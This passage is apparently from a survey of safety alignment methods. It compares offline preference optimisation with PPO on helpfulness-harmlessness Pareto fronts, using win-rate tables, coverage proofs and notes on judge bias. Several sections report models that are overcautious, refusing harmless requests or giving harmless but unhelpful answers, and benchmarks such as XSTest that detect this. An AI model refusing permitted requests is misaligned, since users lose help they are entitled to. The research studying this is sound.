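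Wachi and colleagues trained SACPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, starting from the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B as Safe RLHF. They compared it with the first of three published Safe RLHF models, which had been trained on the same data. GPT-4 scored each answer against the starting model's, and the table gives the win rates. The weights follow from β = 0.1 and the four values of β/λ they tried.

| Model | Weight on safety | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
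|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Set during training | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 0 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| SACPO | 0.50 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO | 0.67 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO | 0.80 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO | 0.91 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| P-SACPO | Chosen by merging | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 1 | 60.5% | 81.1% |

P-SACPO averages the parameters of the helpfulness model and the SACPO model with the most weight on safety. The row shows one of three mixtures.

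Three of the four SACPO models and P-SACPO dominate Safe RLHF. Even the model trained only for harmlessness does, although it leads in helpfulness by less than a point. Safe RLHF's model was therefore not close to the best available trade-off by this judge's standards. Wachi and colleagues say that Safe RLHF is often too cautious and gives harmless but unhelpful answers, which would fit its low helpfulness score.

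But this compares an offline front with a single PPO point. The other two Safe RLHF models came from further rounds of data collection and training, not from different preferences, so they aren't other points on the same front. A PPO run with a different safety threshold might have produced a better trade-off. The comparison also doesn't match the models' KL divergence from the starting model. Raising λ in SACPO increases the total reward while β stays the same, so the safety-heavy models can move further from the starting model.

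The margins are less certain than they appear in the table. GPT-4 evaluated every response three times, and the standard deviations of the win rates were almost all 1.5 points or less. These deviations measure the judge's consistency, not how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. Wachi and colleagues used 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. With 83 prompts, a win rate of about 70% has a standard error of roughly 5 points. The half-point lead in harmlessness at a weight of 0.67 is therefore too small to distinguish from sampling noise, while P-SACPO's 17-point lead in helpfulness is probably real.

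The result also conflicts with the findings of Xu and colleagues, whose well-tuned PPO dominated every DPO model they trained on SafeRLHF data. They merged the helpfulness and safety labels into one preference before training, while SACPO learns from each set in turn. The PPO training and the scoring also differed, so comparing the two papers does not show why their results disagree.

### C-DPO and SafeDPO

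*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) compared another offline method, C-DPO, with a safe RLHF method that uses constrained PPO. It found that C-DPO earned significantly higher rewards under the same safety constraint. The shared constraint makes the difference in reward easier to interpret than if the methods also differed in safety, but the comparison covers only one trade-off.

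SafeDPO is simpler than either SACPO or C-DPO. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start with pairs labeled for helpfulness and a record of whether each response is safe. They then edit the pairs:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair.

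If one response explains how to make a weapon and the other declines to, labelers may find the explanation more helpful, but SafeDPO marks the refusal as preferred. It then trains the model on the edited pairs with ordinary DPO, with an optional margin that pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart.

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO and Safe RLHF from the same model on about 27,000 examples. For SACPO they used the published models, which had a different starting point. They scored harmlessness with a cost model, where a cost of zero or less means a response is safe, and with a GPT judge, where a score above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 counted as harmless. Any bias in the cost model should favor Safe RLHF, because that method's PPO stage also trains against a model's safety scores.

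Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO's answers were safe almost 100% of the time, but that the model was conservative as a result. They describe its helpfulness as competitive rather than superior. SafeDPO aims to give unsafe responses a probability of zero, so it targets one end of the trade-off. Its margin can make a model more cautious in practice but doesn't change the optimum in theory, so it can't replace a preference vector. SafeDPO therefore shows that offline training can produce a very safe model, but it doesn't establish that such training can match the rest of a PPO front.

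The experiments also include XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. This fault cannot be detected by scoring a front only on dangerous prompts, or by using a harmlessness reward that favours such refusals. Adding a test like XSTest to MORLHF and MODPO comparisons would help distinguish safer models from models that simply refuse more.

### Can an AI judge score two objectives separately?

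A Pareto front needs two scores that measure different things, but Wachi and colleagues found that AI judges do not easily separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Following earlier work on Safe RLHF, they used the same dangerous prompts to evaluate both. GPT-4 rated some safety-trained models as more helpful than Wachi and colleagues thought they were. These included the DPO model trained only on harmlessness and the second Safe RLHF model, so the bias could favor either offline methods or PPO.

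The SACPO paper removes one source of confusion by judging helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on dangerous ones, but this also changes the trade-off. When the same answer to a dangerous prompt receives both scores, it has to be either detailed or cautious. With separate prompts, a model that recognized danger perfectly would do well on both scores by helping with every ordinary request and refusing every dangerous one. SACPO's front is therefore not directly comparable with the BeaverTails fronts, in which one answer receives both scores.

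The instructions to the judge can also mix the objectives. The harmlessness prompt that Wachi and colleagues adapted from the Safe RLHF work lists 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and drug abuse. It also includes the instruction that once a response avoids these, "it has to try to bring more helpful information", so two equally safe answers can get different harmlessness scores because one is more useful. The criteria in the helpfulness prompt include politeness, depth and engaging answers. The judge is also instructed to avoid favoring longer answers, but deeper answers tend to be longer.

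These criteria could lower the scores of a method that reaches the harmless end of the front by refusing. PPO easily learns to refuse, according to Zhou and colleagues, so such a judge might mark down MORLHF's harmless models where a reward model would not. A simple test is to give the judge pairs of answers that people consider equally harmless but not equally helpful, and check whether its harmlessness scores differ.

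MODPO's second safety test used a different judge for each objective, GPT-4 for harmlessness and GPT-3.5 for helpfulness, so one axis of the front may be more reliable than the other. Both are old models by 2026 standards. A newer judge may make fewer mistakes, but given the same instructions it would still count helpfulness toward the harmlessness score.

### How much human evidence there is

People supplied many of the labels used for training, including those in BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, but they have rarely judged the resulting fronts. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. Gu and colleagues scored their fronts with reward models, as did Lee and colleagues. Wachi and colleagues remark that GPT-4 overrated safe models, but they base this on their impressions from early experiments, not a formal study.

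Human evaluations of related methods don't show how offline training compares with multi-objective PPO. Dai and colleagues reported that people found Safe RLHF's models more helpful and more harmless than the starting model, but did not compare those models with an offline method. Jang and colleagues, in *Personalized Soups* (2023), merged models trained by reinforcement learning, so their results don't cover offline training either.

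A direct test would be affordable, since comparing two methods on two objectives, with eleven preference vectors and 100 prompts per vector, would take 2,200 pairwise judgements. With one judgement per prompt, each win rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect gaps as large as some of those between MORLHF and the best offline methods. The raters could also flag repetitive answers and needless refusals, which in these experiments sometimes failed to lower the reward scores or even raised them.

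## Limits set by the offline data

An offline method may fail to find a good compromise between objectives because its dataset doesn't contain one. PPO trains online, on responses the model generates as it learns, so it can find responses that the dataset lacks. But it still needs reward models that score them accurately, and those models are usually trained on stored data too. Human raters could show which method gives better answers, but not why a method fails to find a good compromise.

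### When the best compromise is missing

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt. A is helpful but unsafe, B is a refusal, and C is a careful answer that does well on both objectives. The last column shows the ideal model for equal weights and β = 0.1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Starting model | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 47.5% | 24.3% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 47.5% | 24.3% |
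| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5% | 51.4% |

A and B have a combined reward of 0.5, and C has 0.8. The ideal model multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), which is about 148 for A and B and 2,981 for C, and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Now suppose the dataset compares only A with B. At equal weights their combined rewards are the same, so the MODPO loss is lowest when A and B remain equally likely, whatever the probability of C. The starting model already meets this condition, so training leaves C at 5%. The model then averages 0.515 on each objective, compared with 0.654 for the ideal model.

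A missing compromise response hurts the ends of the front much less than the middle. When all the weight is on helpfulness, for example, the ideal model gives A 98.6% of the time, and comparisons of A with B are enough to train a model to avoid B.

PPO would generate C about three times in a batch of 64 responses, and C's share would then change according to the reward models' scores. If C gets its correct combined reward of 0.8, PPO can reach the ideal 51%. At 0.5, C stays at 5%, and at 0.2 it falls to about 0.3%. If the reward models overrate C at 1.2, it rises to 98%. If they were trained only on comparisons of A with B, their training data contains no direct evidence for any of these scores.

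Other prompts may provide indirect evidence about responses like C. If the starting model writes such a response 5% of the time, and labelers see one pair per prompt, about 90% of pairs contain none, but a dataset of 10,000 pairs would still have about 975 that do. A reward model can learn from those pairs to recognize careful answers elsewhere, and an offline method can learn from the same pairs to write them. The example is a worst case because it assumes that nothing learned from one prompt carries over to others.

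The KL penalty also limits how much a missing response matters. At β = 0.5, the ideal model gives C only about 9% of the time. If the starting model gave C once in 100,000 responses, even the ideal model at β = 0.1 would give it only 0.02% of the time. The largest losses occur when the penalty is weak and the data lacks good responses that are uncommon but not extremely rare.

### What coverage theory proves

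Coverage describes how well a dataset represents the responses that a trained model might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used it to compare DPO with reinforcement learning. They assume that the stored responses come from the starting model, and measure coverage by the smallest number C that satisfies

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C$$

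Global coverage requires this for every possible model π, while local coverage requires it only for models within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. In the three-response example, a model that always gave C would be 20 times as likely to give it as the starting model is, so the global constant is 20. If the starting model never gave C, no finite constant would work.

Let J be the average reward minus the KL penalty, and let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the starting model. Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the optimal model is at most of the order of

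$$C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\;\text{for DPO,} \qquad C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\;\text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

The local constant can't exceed the global one, so the guarantee for reinforcement learning is at least as good.

They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. If there are three possible responses and the starting model produces only two of them, a DPO model can learn the rewards of those two almost perfectly and still fail. If it underestimates both rewards by 0.01 at β = 0.1, it gives each response about 90.5% of its correct probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. Since the starting model never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite. Xu and colleagues had used a similar example to show that DPO allows solutions that PPO does not, but in their example DPO's reward errors could be arbitrarily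 large.

PPO avoids this failure because it computes the KL penalty on its own responses, so drifting toward the third response immediately lowers its reward. However, the proof for reinforcement learning requires the reward model's scores to stay within a fixed range, from −R to R. With unlimited scores, a reward model could give the third response such a high score that PPO would fail in the same way. The assumption is reasonable because developers commonly clip or normalize rewards.

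The result provides limited evidence about fronts. The proof limits the KL divergence of the trained model to 2R/β, which is 20 if R is 1 and β is 0.1. In the three-response example, even a model that always gives C is within this limit, with a divergence of about 3, so the local and global constants are both 20 and the two guarantees are the same. The theory separates the methods most clearly when a response is almost or completely absent from the starting model.

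The proofs cover DPO and IPO, and Song and colleagues conjecture that the same reasoning applies to other offline methods that learn by comparing responses. The conjecture would cover MODPO, whose loss also constrains only the pairs in the dataset, but not obviously RiC or ParetoHqD, which imitate selected or scored responses.

Training on stored pairs can also make good responses outside the data more likely. Song and colleagues describe a model whose log-probabilities depend on two features of each response. The features of the second response are the average of those of the first and third, and all three responses start at 33%. If training on the stored pairs raises the second response's log-probability by 1 relative to the first, the shared features raise the third's by 2 relative to the first, and the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. The third response becomes more likely although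 it never appeared in a pair, while both responses in the data become less likely. This is the right result if the third response is the best. Comparing A with B at equal weights has no such effect, because their combined rewards are equal.

### Adding new responses without scoring them

Song and colleagues also propose a compromise called HyPO (Hybrid Preference Optimization). At each step, it computes the DPO loss on stored pairs and a KL penalty on new responses generated by the current model. It needs no reward model because the new responses don't need scores.

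They tested HyPO on Reddit summaries with two small Pythia models, using three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO while staying closer to the starting model, so at least part of DPO's weakness came from drift that training on the stored pairs did not prevent. HyPO's win rates were still lower than those an earlier paper had reported for PPO. DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

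Adding the same penalty to MODPO's loss would not solve the problem of response C. Among all the models that keep A and B equally likely, the starting model has the smallest KL divergence, so HyPO would also leave C at 5%. Unscored responses can prevent drift, but they contain no information about which new responses are better.

### How much of the gap coverage explains

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) found that online methods clearly outperformed offline ones. In its tests, neither poor data coverage nor poor data quality could convincingly explain the gap by itself. The study concludes that on-policy sampling plays a pivotal role.

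Song and colleagues, who published a month later, suggest that coverage may explain results like these. They prove that poor coverage can cause a gap, but this doesn't show that it caused most of the gap in a particular experiment, so the two papers are compatible. The DeepMind ablations are the better guide to practice, although they did not compare Pareto fronts.

The DeepMind study also found that models trained offline were better than models trained online at telling which of two responses people prefer, but worse at writing responses. This is a reason to distrust fronts based on labeled pairs, such as those of COS-DPO and the DPO version of Panacea, because they test what offline models do best.

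PPO can do better than DPO even when its reward models learn from the same preference pairs. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data does, and generating responses adds no new human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) addresses what reinforcement learning adds to fine-tuning. One possible explanation for PPO's advantage is that learning to recognize a good response takes less data than learning to write one. A modest dataset could then be enough to train an accurate reward model, and PPO could use computation instead of further labels to find responses that the reward model scores highly.

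If so, PPO should have little advantage at the harmless end of a front, where refusals are easy both to recognize and to write, and a larger one where answers have to be useful. The safety results of Zhou and colleagues show the reverse, with MORLHF slightly ahead on harmlessness and MODPO generally ahead on helpfulness. These results are only modest evidence against the explanation, because weak reward models or short PPO runs could have hidden an advantage for PPO.

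### How well the common datasets cover the front

MODPO's safety experiments were a favorable case for offline training because the starting model had generated the BeaverTails responses, as the theory assumes. The stored pairs therefore contained the kinds of answers the model was already likely to give. A developer who starts from a different model can't assume that the stored pairs will resemble its answers.

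The question-answering experiments used less favorable data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their own LLaMA model on one part of QA-Feedback, then trained it on comparisons from another part. Other researchers had collected the responses in those comparisons from a different model. MODPO still led MORLHF more clearly on question answering than on safety. MODPO therefore doesn't need data that match its starting model to outperform MORLHF, at least against the PPO runs in that paper.

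HH-RLHF has both problems. Its responses came from Anthropic's models, not from the Llama-2 models used in most front comparisons, and few of the responses score highly on both helpfulness and harmlessness. For ParetoHqD, Gu and colleagues wanted a pool of at least 550 good responses to cover eleven preference vectors. That is about 0.3% of the dataset, yet they expected fewer than that to be undominated. Each preference vector needs 100 examples, so if the pool is near its minimum size, different vectors have to share many examples.

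Offline training on HH-RLHF should therefore have the most trouble with balanced preferences. But in experiments by Gu and colleagues, RiC and ParetoHqD had much larger hypervolumes on this dataset than MORLHF, partly because MORLHF's PPO runs were weak. Both offline methods also add responses that were not in the original dataset.

### Labels that miss part of the front

A dataset can include every kind of response and still have labels that leave out part of the front. Agnihotri and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which the prompt x and the response y are numbers between 0 and 1. They drew both evenly from the whole range, so no region lacked data. In one version, the two rewards are

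$$r_1 = e^{x} + \sqrt{y} - y, \qquad r_2 = -\sin x - y^2$$

The first reward is highest at y = 0.25 and the second at y = 0. The two rewards trade off between these values, and any y above 0.25 is worse than y = 0.25 on both. The table shows how the choice of labels affects DPO.

| Labels in the dataset | What they teach |
|---|---|
| First reward only | Move toward 0.25 and ignore the second reward |
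| Second reward only | Move toward 0 and ignore the first reward |
| Only pairs on which both labels agree | Avoid high values, with little guidance on compromises |
| A weighted sum of the rewards | Move toward one compromise, about 0.15 at equal weights |

Agnihotri and colleagues report that all these approaches missed large parts of the front. Maximizing the first reward while setting a minimum for the second, as MOPO does, came close to the front. However, the weighted sum fails here only because each dataset uses one set of weights. Every value between 0 and 0.25 is the best choice for some set of weights, so training with several sets could trace the whole front.

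The second version is harder for weights:

$$r_1 = (x+y)^2, \qquad r_2 = \log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$$

In the toy problem, raising y always improves the first reward and lowers the second, so the two rewards rank every pair in opposite orders. Labels are drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so a pair's two labels match only when chance has reversed one of them. A weighted sum of the rewards is always highest at y = 0 or y = 1, so no weights select a value in between.

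Those middle values can be poor compromises, though. At x = 0, a model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 and −0.41. A model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability averages 0.5 and −0.35, which is better on both rewards. As in the proof by Zhong and colleagues, weighting the rewards can reach every optimal trade-off if the model can randomize its answers. The constrained method has an advantage only over models that always give the same answer to a prompt.

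Discarding pairs with conflicting labels from a real dataset removes the examples that show where objectives trade off. MODPO keeps these pairs, but this doesn't guarantee a better model. In MOPO's three-objective test on Zephyr-7B, DPO trained only on pairs with agreeing labels scored higher than MODPO on every objective.

Agnihotri and colleagues also tested how MOPO treats a response that never appears in the data. They started with three equally likely responses and included only two of them in the labeled pairs. As they weakened the KL penalty, MOPO gave the third response less and less probability. This protects against the failure Song and colleagues describe, in which an unseen response gains probability by accident. But in the earlier example, it would also push C, the best compromise, below 5%.

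### Online DPO with several objectives

Some researchers think fresh on-policy data matters more than the choice between DPO and PPO. The DeepMind study's emphasis on sampling supports this view, as do the results of Xu and colleagues, in which iterative DPO closed most of DPO's gap to PPO on HH-RLHF. Song and colleagues also cite Tajwar and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that combining on-policy data with a DPO-style loss works best.

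Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, applied this combination to several objectives. Their method, MO-ODPO, trains a single conditioned model:

1. Draw a preference vector from a Dirichlet distribution and write the weights at the start of a prompt.
2. Generate two responses from the current model.
3. Score both with a reward model for each objective, and add up the scores using the weights.
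4. Mark the response with the higher total as preferred, and update the model with the DPO loss.

They tested it on two versions of Google's PaLM 2, called XS and XXS, with helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF and with summary quality and factual consistency on Reddit posts. There were four baselines:

- Rewarded Soups, which merges models trained by reinforcement learning.
- ODPO Soups, which merges models trained with online DPO.
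- P-MORL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a single model with the weights in its prompt.
- RiC, with an offline stage and two stages of newly generated responses.

The reinforcement learning baselines used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. Gupta and colleagues gave each method a similar amount of compute and evaluated each front at eleven preference vectors. MO-ODPO's front dominated those of every baseline except ODPO Soups, on both datasets and with both model sizes. ODPO Soups scored higher on the individual objectives but balanced them less well.

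Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared 1,000 responses, with 80% of the weight on one objective or the other. To win on a prompt, a method had to be better on one quality and at least tie on the other, and Gemini's verdict had to stay the same when the answers were swapped. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the baselines', so its lead did not depend entirely on the training reward models.

MO-ODPO had its lowest win rate against P-MORL. Both methods train one conditioned model on its own responses and differ mainly in the algorithm, so a small gap between them fits the view that on-policy data matters most. But the algorithm still had some effect. ODPO Soups and Rewarded Soups both merge models trained on their own responses, and ODPO Soups reached higher individual rewards.

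RiC produced a well-spread front early in training but then stopped improving. After one pass through the data, MO-ODPO already had higher rewards but covered little of the front, and further training increased its coverage. The difference may come partly from how often each method generates new responses. RiC does so in a few large batches, while MO-ODPO does so at every update.

These experiments can't show how much the fresh data contributed, because they include neither MODPO nor an offline version of MO-ODPO. Gupta and colleagues mention that MODPO had limited success in earlier experiments, but they did not run it themselves. They also did not train a separate model with reinforcement learning for each preference vector, so there is no direct comparison with MORLHF.

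### The MO-ODPO rerun that collapsed

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce MO-ODPO's wide fronts. They rebuilt the method for Llama-2 7B with LoRA and tried three learning rates, three settings for the distribution of weights and two KL coefficients. On BeaverTails, the model's responses barely changed with the stated preferences. Training for up to four passes raised the rewards slightly but did not widen the front.

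They suggest that the way MO-ODPO labels its pairs can keep its Pareto front narrow. Suppose one response scores (0.6, 0.5) and another scores (0.5, 0.4). The first wins whatever the weights are, so the pair can't teach the model to respond to the weights. If the scores are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5) instead, the first wins only when the first objective has more than 40% of the weight, so the pair can teach the model to respond to the weights. If a model's responses to the same prompt rarely trade one objective against the other like this, its front can't widen.

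The DPO loss also doesn't account for how much better the preferred response is. A response that wins by 0.01 gets the same label as one that wins by 1, whereas PPO makes a larger update for a larger advantage.

This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Lee and colleagues also found that the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models rank most pairs of responses from the SFT model in opposite orders. If the same was true of the pairs used to train MO-ODPO, the weights would have determined most of the labels. The differences between two responses to the same prompt may have been too small or too noisy to learn from.

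Lee and colleagues caution that their setup, not the method, may have caused the collapse, because the original experiments used a larger model, longer training and full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. Model size alone is a less convincing explanation, because Gupta and colleagues also got a strong front from the smaller PaLM 2 XXS. Their models had already been instruction-tuned, which may have made them better at following the weights in a prompt.

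The distribution of weights also mattered in the original experiments. On HH-RLHF, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights pulled the whole front toward one point. Fresh data therefore doesn't guarantee a wide front. MAESTRO trained on its own responses in the same setup as the rerun and did produce a wide front, so the loss and the choice of training preferences can also determine how wide the front is.

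### New responses in nominally offline methods

The distinction between offline and online methods is less clear than their names suggest. The table shows where each method gets new responses and how it uses them.

| Method | When it generates responses | How it judges them |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO | Never | Not applicable |
| HyPO | At every update | By KL divergence only |
| SIPO | In a self-improvement stage | By the implicit rewards of its own models |
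| RiC | In one or more later stages | By reward scores |
| ParetoHqD | Once, between two stages | By reward scores |
| MO-ODPO | At every update | By which of two responses has the higher weighted score |
| MORLHF | At every update | By weighted reward scores |

SIPO comes from *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025). As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method first trains one model per objective. It then mixes the models' next-token predictions at several fixed weights to generate new responses, keeps those that dominate the original responses, and fine-tunes on the resulting pairs. It measures dominance by the models' implicit rewards, computed from their log ratios to the starting model, as in DPO.

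SIPO can add better responses without an outside reward model, but its implicit rewards still depend on the original pairs. Requiring dominance may also be too strict. For example, if the original pair is A, scoring (1, 0), and B, scoring (0, 1), SIPO would discard a response C scoring (0.8, 0.8) because C dominates neither, even if SIPO generated C and scored it correctly.

RiC has a less demanding filter. In Lee and colleagues' version, each later stage generated 20,000 responses, set a threshold at the 70th percentile of each reward, and fine-tuned the model for 4,000 steps. Responses that score well on both rewards could still be scarce. If the scores were roughly normal and had a correlation of about −0.65, as they measured on BeaverTails, only about 2% of responses would pass both thresholds, or around 330 of the 20,000. If the rewards were unrelated, 9% would pass.

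ParetoHqD selects even more narrowly, keeping only 50 of 10,000 new responses for each preference. The models that generate these responses were already trained on some of the best examples in HH-RLHF, so good compromises may be more common among the new responses than in the original dataset. Gu and colleagues give no hypervolume for the first stage alone, so it is unknown how much of ParetoHqD's lead over MORLHF comes from the new responses. Generating them takes most of the method's GPU hours, so training on stored data alone uses much less compute, but it produced a worse front.
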